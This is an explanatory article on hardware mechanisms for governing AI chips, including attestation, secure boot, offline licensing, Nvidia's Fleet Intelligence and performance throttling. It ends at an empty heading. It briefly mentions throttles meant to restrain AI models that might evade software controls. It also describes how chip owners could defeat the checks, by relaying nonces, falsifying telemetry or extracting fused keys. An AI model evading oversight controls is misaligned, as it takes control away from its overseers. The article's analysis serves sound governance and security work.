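# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips

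## What hardware-enabled mechanisms are and what each is meant to do

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to AI chips that report, prove or restrict how someone uses those chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres are the best-known kind. Some proposed mechanisms would only produce trustworthy information, such as a count of the operations a chip has performed. Others would slow or stop a chip whose owner lacks authorisation. Researchers and governments have considered these mechanisms mainly for enforcing export controls and checking that developers or states follow rules about large training runs.

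Definitions differ in breadth. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers any solution that relies on functions embedded in AI hardware, including network cards and switches. It also counts changes made only to firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device, if they use security features the chip already has. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers a narrower category of "on-chip governance mechanisms", meaning secure physical mechanisms built into chips or associated hardware.

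Whether hardware-enabled mechanisms already exist depends on how broadly the term is defined. In the broad sense, they do. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But when CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* came out in December 2024, no widely deployed technical measure stopped an unauthorised person from using an AI chip after export.

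### Why chips attract governance proposals

Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it around the world, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms: large training runs need power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and regulators can count operations as a rough proxy for capability.

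The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers). A chip that sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need nearly 800 years to do that much work, while 10,000 such chips would need about a month. Frontier developers therefore buy chips in bulk, and O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical scale. Yet high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect almost no other electronics.

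AI chip production is also concentrated in a few firms, with Nvidia dominating design and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominating fabrication. TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CNAS inferred that only a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate to get a mechanism into every cutting-edge AI chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out the drawback that any such scheme depends on the cooperation of very few private companies.

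Chips on their own give no outward sign of how they are being used. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), nuclear inspectors can measure how far a facility has enriched its uranium, but inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces separating permitted computations from prohibited ones. Power meters help only a little, since a climate simulation can draw power much as a training run does. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

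An exporter also cannot see where a chip goes after the sale. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to fill both gaps by making the chip itself a source of evidence or a point of control.

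### Clusters, signatures and nonces

Training a large model takes a cluster of chips joined by fast links. The chips split the work and must repeatedly combine their partial results, so slow links would waste much of the cluster's computing power. Some proposals therefore restrict the links rather than the arithmetic each chip can do.

Most of the other mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A signer holds a secret number, the signing key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use that key to compute a valid signature for a different one. Changing a single bit of the message makes the check fail. A chip that carries its maker's public key can therefore reject firmware that its maker did not sign.

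A signature proves who issued a message but not when. If a chip needs a signed permission each month, its owner could record January's message and feed it to the chip again in February. A nonce, a fresh random number, prevents this. The chip generates the nonce, the issuer signs the permission together with it, and the chip accepts only a signature that covers the nonce it has just generated. When an outside party wants fresh evidence from a chip, that party supplies the nonce and the chip signs it.

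### One chip from factory to data centre

If a chip carried every mechanism in the literature, its maker would fix a secret key in it during manufacture, unique to that chip, along with the public keys it would need later. The small part holding these keys is the root of trust, and all the chip's other security checks depend on it. Those checks can be trusted only if the chip was designed and manufactured honestly, which outsiders have trouble confirming. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the available countermeasures and found that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

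With secure boot, a chip starts up using only firmware that has a valid signature. Remote attestation lets a distant party, such as a cloud customer or a regulator, verify the chip's identity and what software it has loaded. The party sends a nonce, a value used only once, and the chip returns a signed report of this information. The report does not show what the owner will do with the chip.

Offline licensing requires a chip to have a signed, expiring authorisation, which the chip checks itself without a network connection. The licence may run for a set time or a set amount of work, and when it runs out the chip slows down or stops. CNAS stresses that the issuer can decline to renew a licence but cannot shut down the chip remotely at will. Proposals often tie renewal to location. Servers at known places time a chip's replies to work out the farthest away it could be, and the issuer renews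 licences only for chips in permitted regions.

A bandwidth limit restricts how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. In a design called a fixed set, the chip can exchange data at full speed only with designated chips. The owner could still run models and train small ones, but would struggle to combine thousands of chips for a frontier training run.

Once work begins, a meter counts operations, elapsed time, power or data sent to memory in a way that others can trust. The totals indicate how large a job was. Workload verification tries to establish what kind of job it was, such as whether the chip was training a model or running one, or whether a developer kept a forbidden dataset out of training. One way to do this is to use a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. A developer could use it to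 prove a property of a training run to a regulator without handing over the code or data.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing the chip with a second processor, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors what enters and leaves the chip and can produce verifiable records for outsiders. Its firmware can optionally enforce rules, such as a cap on total training compute. Manufacturers would mostly have to build this into new chips, though *The Open-Weight Paradox* says they might be able to retrofit partial versions to existing ones.

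### Four design choices

Designers face four choices that are largely independent of one another, and two proposals with the same name can differ on all of them.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms differ in function. Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which detects what people use computing power for, from verification, which confirms a user's claim, and enforcement, which constrains the user. Verification depends on the user's cooperation, so it can help a company show that it stayed under a threshold, but a smuggler will decline to take part. CNAS therefore pairs verification with operating licences, so that an owner who refuses a legally required check can lose the use of the chip.

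A mechanism's location largely determines how soon it could be deployed and how well it could withstand attack. Firmware is quickest, since a maker can send it to chips with suitable security hardware that customers already own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware-based off-switch as the fastest option, but one open to physical attacks on single points of failure. The paper's alternative is to scatter thousands of small security blocks across a future chip, each of which checks for authorisation on its own. An enclosure instead concentrates the defence in one hardened boundary. Ansari compares the three approaches for metering and rates reusing existing performance counters as the cheapest and weakest, because engineers designed those counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Scattered blocks offer redundancy but are exposed across the chip's surface.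 An enclosure is easier to harden but leaves a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow a chip to pass all its traffic through a guarantee processor.

Mechanisms also differ in whether anyone can change the rule after the chip ships. A limit fixed in silicon is predictable for the buyer, but it becomes outdated. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given capability requires. For this reason, CNAS prefers a bandwidth limit whose parameters the exporter can update. O'Gara and colleagues also argue for flexibility. Because hardware takes years to reach the market, they say researchers should give policymakers options before anyone knows which rules policymakers will want.

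The last choice is who controls the rule, which matters more if the rule can be updated. Whoever holds the signing key can issue licences or rewrite the rules. The key holder could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a government. Control could also be shared by a group, if the chip accepts only messages signed by several parties, such as three governments out of five. CNAS suggests that licences could require the agreement of both governments and companies. The cryptography for this is well understood, but it is much less clear how to agree on who belongs to the group and what happens when a member stops responding.

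### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 is the fullest attempt to rank these ideas. It covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It gives each mechanism one or more of four feasibility ratings, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use to track an invention from concept to working product. The table below keeps those ratings but sorts the mechanisms by whether they rely on a feature of the chip.

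| Feasibility tier | Criterion | Measures outside the chip | Features in or on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud billing records; power monitoring; workload classification in cooperative clouds; trade-data analysis; inspections; cloud access control; export controls; licensing by reporting | None |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identity checks; chip registries; classification that withstands evasion; external limits on networking; wider supply-chain controls | Software-based location checks; remote attestation on existing commercial features |
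| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | None | Metering; workload attestation; proof of training; flexHEG claims; attestation that withstands strong attackers; off-switches; remote disablement; hardware-enforced licensing |
| Speculative | Concept without a clear path to implementation | None | Control of training runs by several parties; on-chip bandwidth limits |

Sorted this way, the top tier contains nothing that depends on a security feature in a chip. Roughly half of the 20 mechanisms are administrative or work from outside the chip, as export controls and inspections do. Many mechanisms on the list are ready today, but it would be misleading to call them hardware-level. Some entries also overlap. Signed, expiring permission to operate appears under remote attestation, off-switches, remote disablement and compute licensing, so the list contains fewer than 20 distinct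 mechanisms.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari did not formally survey experts, took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along than the open literature indicates. Some ratings also mix different questions. Remote disablement, for example, is rated "requires R&D" on technical grounds and "speculative" on political ones. The scheme is still useful as a rough ordering, and its main finding, that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature, does not depend on any single rating.

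### How the idea developed

Much of the current discussion goes back to a request for comment that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2023, while it was tightening export controls on AI chips. BIS asked for technical solutions that would keep controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train powerful "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses. Chips with such a safeguard could then be exempt from the controls. As an example, BIS described a set of up to 256 AI chips that communicate freely among themselves but can transfer no more than one gigabyte a second to or from anything outside the set, in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others by cryptographic signature, with the private keys stored in a tamper-proof root of trust.

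Two papers followed in January 2024. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip that would stop the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND answered the request more directly, citing in their title the export classifications from which compliant chips would be exempt. According to Ansari, they developed a fixed-set design and an offline licensing scheme, and concluded that such mechanisms needed more research before they could be trusted in an adversary's hands.

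The flexHEG proposal of August 2024, from an original concept by David Dalrymple, was more ambitious than earlier proposals. The flexHEG *Memo* (2024) has two central requirements. There must be no technically viable way around the compliance check short of destroying the device, and a multilateral body must be able to change the rules without new hardware. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the design at greater length the same month.

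The two lines of work differ on how much a chip can do alone. CNAS expected that governments would still have to track who owns the chips and, where required, inspect them for tampering. According to the *Memo*, on-device checking would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections, but that holds only if the enclosure can withstand attack by a state with a laboratory. The *Memo* also set the end of 2025 as the target for compelling prototypes, but when Ansari reviewed the literature in April 2026, neither flexHEG nor the embedded off-switch had reached fabrication or physical attack testing. Meanwhile, in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export.

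### What kinds of evidence exist

Each kind of evidence on whether these mechanisms can work addresses a different question. Chips already on sale show which functions run reliably at scale, though their makers built the security features mainly to protect cloud customers, not to resist physical tampering by the chip's owner. Design studies can establish that a mechanism is coherent and estimate its size. A prototype also shows that it works, but its resistance to attack remains unknown until skilled people have tried to break it.

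The best guide to how well these mechanisms would withstand attack is the record of comparable systems, such as game consoles and earlier trusted execution environments, whose owners or attackers had strong reasons to defeat them. The stakes and the attackers' budgets were different, so the record suggests more about how protections tend to fail than about how often those on AI chips would. Estimates of cost and of the existing stock of chips bear on how long ungoverned chips would remain useful, but they depend on assumptions about production and lifespan. Laws, export rules and company announcements are evidence of what governments and firms will accept, though a government can mandate a mechanism before it is secure.

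## Roots of trust, secure boot and remote attestation in today's AI chips

Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs check their own firmware when they start and can sign a report of what they have loaded. According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their start-up firmware since the V100, part of the Volta generation. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and defences against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock to make it skip a check. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and preceded Blackwell and Vera Rubin, added a root of trust on the chip itself and measured boot, in which the chip records what it loads as well as checking it.

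Nvidia publishes only an outline of how this works inside the chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest for the H100. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver (the software the host computer uses to control the GPU), intercepted messages between the host and the chip, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

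### How the GPU starts

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on each GPU. The key is unique to that chip, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the chip, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

When the GPU powers on, several small processors start in sequence, and each checks the firmware of the next. Some boards also carry an external root of trust, a controller made by Microchip, which checks the firmware of the GPU's first internal processor, the Foundation Security Processor. That processor's unchangeable start-up code then checks the same firmware again.

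The GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip, starts next. Its firmware comes from the host computer, bundled with Nvidia's driver. The driver places two firmware images in the host's memory and gives the Foundation Security Processor the first image's location, hash and signature. (A hash is a short digest of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.) The Foundation Security Processor copies the image, verifies Nvidia's signature and lets it run. That image then loads the second one into the GPU's own memory and verifies it too. The owner controls the host's memory and could replace either image there, but the GPU will run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

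As the GPU boots, it measures its firmware by computing and storing hashes of what it loads. It then combines the fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key. Altered firmware produces different measurements and therefore a different key, so a chip cannot load it and keep signing reports with the old attestation key.

Five certificates connect the GPU's attestation key to Nvidia. The chip's fused key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and Nvidia's provisioning authority signs the certificate for the fused key. Two more certificates, one of them for the GPU model, lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver the other three. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

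Parts of this account are inferred. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, but in the company's patents, a different engine, SEC2, does this. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia probably moved the function as the design evolved, and argue that the change doesn't affect security because both engines are inside the trusted part of the chip. A cloud customer can probably accept that, but a government that wanted to check for itself what the firmware does would have more trouble, since most of the firmware is closed.

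### Other accelerators and open designs

Only Nvidia could have added these functions to its GPUs. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier research design, Graviton (2018), that required changes to the GPU's command processor. Its developers could not make those changes to a proprietary chip, so they could only evaluate the design by emulation. Researchers have also studied confidential computing on intelligence processing units and neural processing units, accelerators whose hardware they can generally customise more freely.

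AMD's server processors have their own isolation and attestation features, and Nvidia's confidential mode requires either these or Intel's equivalent. Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centres for its own purposes. Because Google both owns the machines and verifies them, it has no reason to defeat the check.

An open design would let outsiders read what Gu and colleagues had to infer. OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowRISC manages, is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia specified together, is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into a larger processor such as a CPU or GPU. Either could anchor the kind of start-up sequence described above. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommended both as possible bases for a flexHEG's guarantee processor.

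Anyone can search a published design for errors or hidden functions, but that does not show that a given chip matches the design. Ilhan and colleagues surveyed this manufacturing problem. A maker could also build an open root of trust and still be the only party able to sign its firmware.

### One attestation exchange

Suppose a cloud customer wants to check a GPU before sending it confidential data. The customer's verification software and the GPU go through these steps:

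1. The verifier generates a nonce of 32 bytes, one of 2<sup>256</sup> possible values.
2. The verifier collects the certificate chain and checks each signature up to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU produces a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, and signs it with the attestation key. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
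4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's signed reference measurements for those versions.
6. The verifier compares the records with the reference measurements. If one does not match, the GPU fails.

The customer can run the comparison locally or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes both routes. The local route still depends on Nvidia, because the verifier needs Nvidia's reference measurements and revocation service.

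Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a group of Blackwell GPUs, which share a nonce but have different device identifiers. It lists the hardware model and the driver version, 590.48.01, and shows that secure boot is on, debugging is off and the measurements match. The certificates for the attestation reports expire on 31 December 9999, so in practice a chip's identity is permanent. The certificates for the reference measurements expire in late 2027, and Nvidia will have to renew them if it wants verifiers to keep accepting these versions.

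### What a passing report proves

Provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret, a passing report is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with a particular identity answered the request, that it had loaded firmware Nvidia recognises, and that its measured settings were the ones Nvidia expects. If the verifier requires debugging functions to be disabled, a passing report is also good evidence that they were.

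According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, hardware protections stop anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset. An attestation report therefore stays valid until that reset, after which the verifier needs a new one. The verifier also has to decide which firmware versions to accept, because old firmware with a known flaw can still match the reference measurements for its own version unless Nvidia has revoked those measurements.

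The firmware check is probably the most useful part for governance. Several proposed mechanisms, including some forms of licensing and metering, could run as firmware. If Nvidia shipped such firmware, an attestation report could show that a chip was running it and not an older version without the mechanism.

An attestation report contains little information about how the chip is used. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields for each GPU in the current version of the attestation result, covering certificates, signatures, versions, identifiers and security settings. None of them gives the chip's owner, customer or location, the program it is running or the number of operations it has performed. Two GPUs could return the same measurements even if one were training a prohibited model and the other were forecasting the weather.

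The GPU's report also contains little information about the host computer, which determines what work the GPU does and supplies the data. Intel therefore recommends a composite check, in which the host's CPU produces its own signed evidence about the virtual machine (an isolated software computer running on the host). Intel's service verifies that evidence, and Nvidia's verifies the GPU. A verifier then learns about both the GPU and the software environment that controls it, but still does not know the workload unless it also knows what the measured software will do with the code and data it receives.

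### Confidential computing on GPUs

Nvidia developed GPU attestation largely for confidential computing, the use of trusted execution environments to keep a cloud customer's work secret from the cloud's operator. A GPU cannot provide this protection without an Intel or AMD processor that runs the customer's work in a confidential virtual machine, encrypting the virtual machine's memory and isolating it from the rest of the host. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the host also needs a compatible hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into virtual machines.

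The GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so confidential mode keeps outsiders away from the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the CPU. When the mode starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts its data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, where the host can see only the ciphertext. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way.

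Gu and colleagues tested how well this blocks the host's access. They read the H100's entire 16-megabyte window of control registers in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. Outside confidential mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. Nvidia has not documented what most of these remaining fields do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay open.

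They also traced six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On one, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of their metadata readable. A hostile host could change that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could not determine whether the path for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its GPUs, was secure, because parts of that software are closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia. These weaknesses are peripheral and less serious than the breaks in other trusted execution environments that a later section covers.

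The slowdown comes mainly from encryption and the extra copying through bounce buffers. A job that loads a model once and then computes for a long time should therefore lose little speed, while one that constantly exchanges data with the CPU should lose more. The benchmark study *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), citing Nvidia engineers, describes the slowdown for computing inside the GPU as minimal. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt traffic on the link to the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because it removes the bounce buffer, but the CPU and any switch on the link must also support it.

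Support for confidential computing across several GPUs has changed quickly. Gu and colleagues had a machine with eight H100s but could test only one, because its confidential mode did not work across several GPUs. Older papers that describe multi-GPU work as unsupported reflect that stage. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed two modes that assign up to eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. The Hopper mode works only on certain air-cooled eight-GPU systems and does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs, whereas the Blackwell mode does.

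Eight GPUs are a small part of a training cluster. A run on 100,000 chips would need 12,500 groups of eight, and data passing between groups would leave the protected area, so the developer would have to encrypt it separately. Intel's attestation service has a similar limit, currently accepting at most eight GPUs per request. A verifier could send 12,500 requests fairly easily, but it would be harder to show that all 100,000 chips were running the same job and that no other chips were involved.

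Confidential mode also conflicts with reusing a GPU's existing performance counters as meters. Nvidia disables the counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A meter for confidential workloads would need another source of data, or a way to release totals too coarse to reveal the customer's work.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia also uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software for data-centre operators who wanted to find overheating, failing parts and idle machines. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number O'Gara and colleagues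 give for a single frontier developer's cluster.

The operator installs a program called an agent on each GPU server and enrols it with a token from Nvidia. Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) is open source, so customers can read the code to check what it collects. It gathers each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors, along with data on the server's processor, disks and network. By default it sends health data to Nvidia's cloud service every minute, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard. The agent cannot change how the GPU operates.

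Attestation runs in a separate loop, once a day by default. The agent obtains signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the reference measurements and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says operators can use the check to confirm that every GPU is genuine and that its configuration is up to date and has not been tampered with.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent supports more GPU generations than its attestation feature does. According to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.4 added support for Ampere and Ada Lovelace, a generation contemporary with Hopper. But Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential mode.

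| GPU generation | Fleet Intelligence telemetry | Fleet Intelligence attestation | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere, Ada Lovelace | Yes | No | No |
| Hopper | Yes | No | Up to eight GPUs; links between them unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, outside confidential mode | Up to eight GPUs; links between them encrypted |
| Rubin | Yes | Yes, outside confidential mode | Not covered in the August 2025 white paper |

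Surprisingly, Fleet Intelligence does not use the signed report that a Hopper H100 can produce in confidential mode. The service therefore offers telemetry for all the H100s already in data centres without cryptographic proof of which chip it came from.

It is also less clear how the service establishes location. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the service uses server telemetry and communications delays. The agent can also label servers at the same site with a "compute zone", but according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the operator types in this label when enrolling. An operator who had moved chips illegally could therefore enter the old site.

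### When the owner is the suspect

In confidential computing, a customer verifies the GPU because the cloud operator might attack it. If the GPU fails the check or does not respond, the customer can refuse to send data. A regulator checking on a chip's owner has no comparable option, because the owner already has the chip and the data. Unless a law, contract or licence penalises the owner for not responding, the owner can ignore the request and keep using the chip.

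The owner can easily ignore it with today's software. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide documents a setting that turns attestation off, and the owner can also stop the agent, unenrol it or block its network connection. None of these steps disables the GPU. These options make sense in a monitoring tool that customers install for their own benefit, but enforcement would need a rule for missing reports. That rule would have to allow for honest failures. For example, when Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's composite check returns an error and no result.

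An owner who cooperates with attestation can still mislead the regulator about where a chip is. In the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS described, for example, if a regulator later sent each chip a nonce, a server left in Malaysia could forward the nonces to the chips in China and return their signed reports. Every signature would be valid because it came from a genuine chip. The attestation reports alone would not expose the detour, but measuring how long the replies take could.

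Telemetry is easier to falsify. Nvidia's *Architecture* guide for the agent shows readings passing from the GPU through the driver and two more layers of software on the owner's computer before the agent collects them. The guide describes no step at which the GPU signs them. The owner could modify any of that software, or write a different program that sends plausible numbers. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature lets an auditor confirm that Nvidia issued the report, but the utilisation or location data in it is no more reliable than the software that supplied it.

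The owner also has physical possession of the chip and as much time as they want. Nertney and Mandakolathur count basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the CPU and the GPU, among the threats Nvidia tries to stop. They place sophisticated physical attacks and attacks that only deny service out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, since a reputable operator is unlikely to open up its chips in a laboratory, but a state evading export controls might. If the state extracted one chip's fused secret, it could produce valid attestation reports for that chip on an ordinary computer without a GPU, until Nvidia found out and revoked the chip's certificate.

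Finally, the regulator would have to trust Nvidia at nearly every step. Nvidia installs the device key, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and decides which measurements count as correct. The US government may accept that, because it can regulate the company and demand access to its records. Another government using the same reports to verify a treaty with the United States would have to trust a company under US jurisdiction, and it could not inspect most of the firmware that the reports measure.

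## Designs for chips that stop without a valid licence

An owner who ignores an attestation request can keep using the chip. Offline licensing removes that option because the chip stops unless it has a current authorisation. The issuer doesn't need to find the chip or send it a command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives this as the main reason for the approach, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

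### How a chip checks a licence

In the basic scheme, the chip, its owner and the licence issuer go through these steps:

1. The chip generates a nonce and outputs it.
2. The owner passes the nonce to the issuer, along with any information the issuer requires, such as where the chip is.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a short message containing the nonce and an allowance, and sends this licence back.
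4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

The owner can carry these messages by any route, since a forged or altered licence fails the check in step 4.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware version that uses licence numbers instead of nonces. Each licence is for one chip and grants it a set number of clock cycles. The example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup>, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any it has already used. This lets the issuer send several licences in advance, so the chip can start the next one without interrupting its work.

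The chip then has to store the last number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Fuses would work, because nobody can restore a blown fuse, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life would need licences that lasted at least 18 days on average. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes a nonce as a fallback.

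Sending licences in advance also lets owners stockpile them and keep chips running after the issuer stops granting new ones. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand an attestation report showing that a chip has used its earlier ones. Nonces prevent stockpiling because each licence works only with the nonce the chip is holding at the time.

A firmware design also requires the chip to reject older firmware that lacks the licence check. Chips do this with a version counter that can only go up, and Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists this kind of rollback protection. But an owner who already has the chips could decline the update that adds licensing. Petrie suggests encouraging owners to install it by making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. A flaw in any signed release could also last indefinitely, since an owner could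 keep a chip on that version.

### What the allowance counts

A licence could limit clock cycles, operations or energy. The table gives the limit on each that would allow 30 days of continuous work by a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and draws 700 watts.

| Unit | 30-day allowance | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Every AI chip can count them, and they track running time closely | An idle chip uses up its allowance while it is switched on |
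| Operations | 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Comparable with legal thresholds for training | The counter must cover every way the chip can do arithmetic |
| Energy | About 500 kilowatt-hours | Rises with use, whatever the type of work | A more efficient chip does more work for the same allowance |

Petrie chose clock cycles because the aim was only to turn chips on or off, and running time is simple to regulate. A chip also has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering. A limit on operations would suit a regulator who cared about the size of training runs, but it would need a more trustworthy meter.

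A licence measured in cycles, operations or energy is used up only while the chip runs, so unused licences stored with a chip would still be valid after a year in a warehouse. To enforce an expiry date, the chip would need a trusted clock that kept running with the power off.

### Slowing down or stopping

The January 2024 design by Kulp and colleagues at RAND slows a chip down when its licence expires. Ansari reports that the GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance. RAND suggested that chip makers could adapt the H100's existing performance counters and add logic to enforce maximum values set by the licence.

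At 1% of normal speed, a chip could still save its work, run diagnostics and request a new licence, but it would be nearly useless for training. The 10,000 chips that could complete a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation training run in about a month at full speed would need nearly eight years. However, an owner with 100,000 slowed chips would have the equivalent of 1,000 normal ones if they still worked together efficiently, and could finish the same run in less than ten months. A full stop would prevent this, but it does more harm if the licence issuer makes a mistake.

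*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests another way to soften a licence requirement: always let an unlicensed device perform a basic set of safe actions. This would burden honest users less than a uniform slowdown, but the device would have to identify which actions were safe.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) studied how to slow a chip by degrees. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running typical language-model workloads and restricted different parts of its memory system. They selected four throttles: the size, delay and bandwidth of the L2 cache (a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares), and the rate of access to the smaller memories beside the processing cores. They wanted to restrain AI models that might evade software controls, but an expired licence could in principle trigger the same throttles.

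The results depended heavily on the workload. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, then generates its answer piece by piece. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its capacity reduced performance on prompt processing by up to 80% but barely affected generation, while making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced generation performance by 80% with little effect on prompt processing. A regulator who wanted to slow both would need to combine throttles, or reduce clock speeds, which affects other kinds of work too.

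The throttles need little circuitry and act quickly. Ma and Forzani estimate that the throttles would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. However, an 80% cut leaves a chip with 20 times the performance that RAND's design would allow. The cut would slow down a user under suspicion, but a smuggler could make up the loss with five times as many chips.

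### What happened to Intel On Demand

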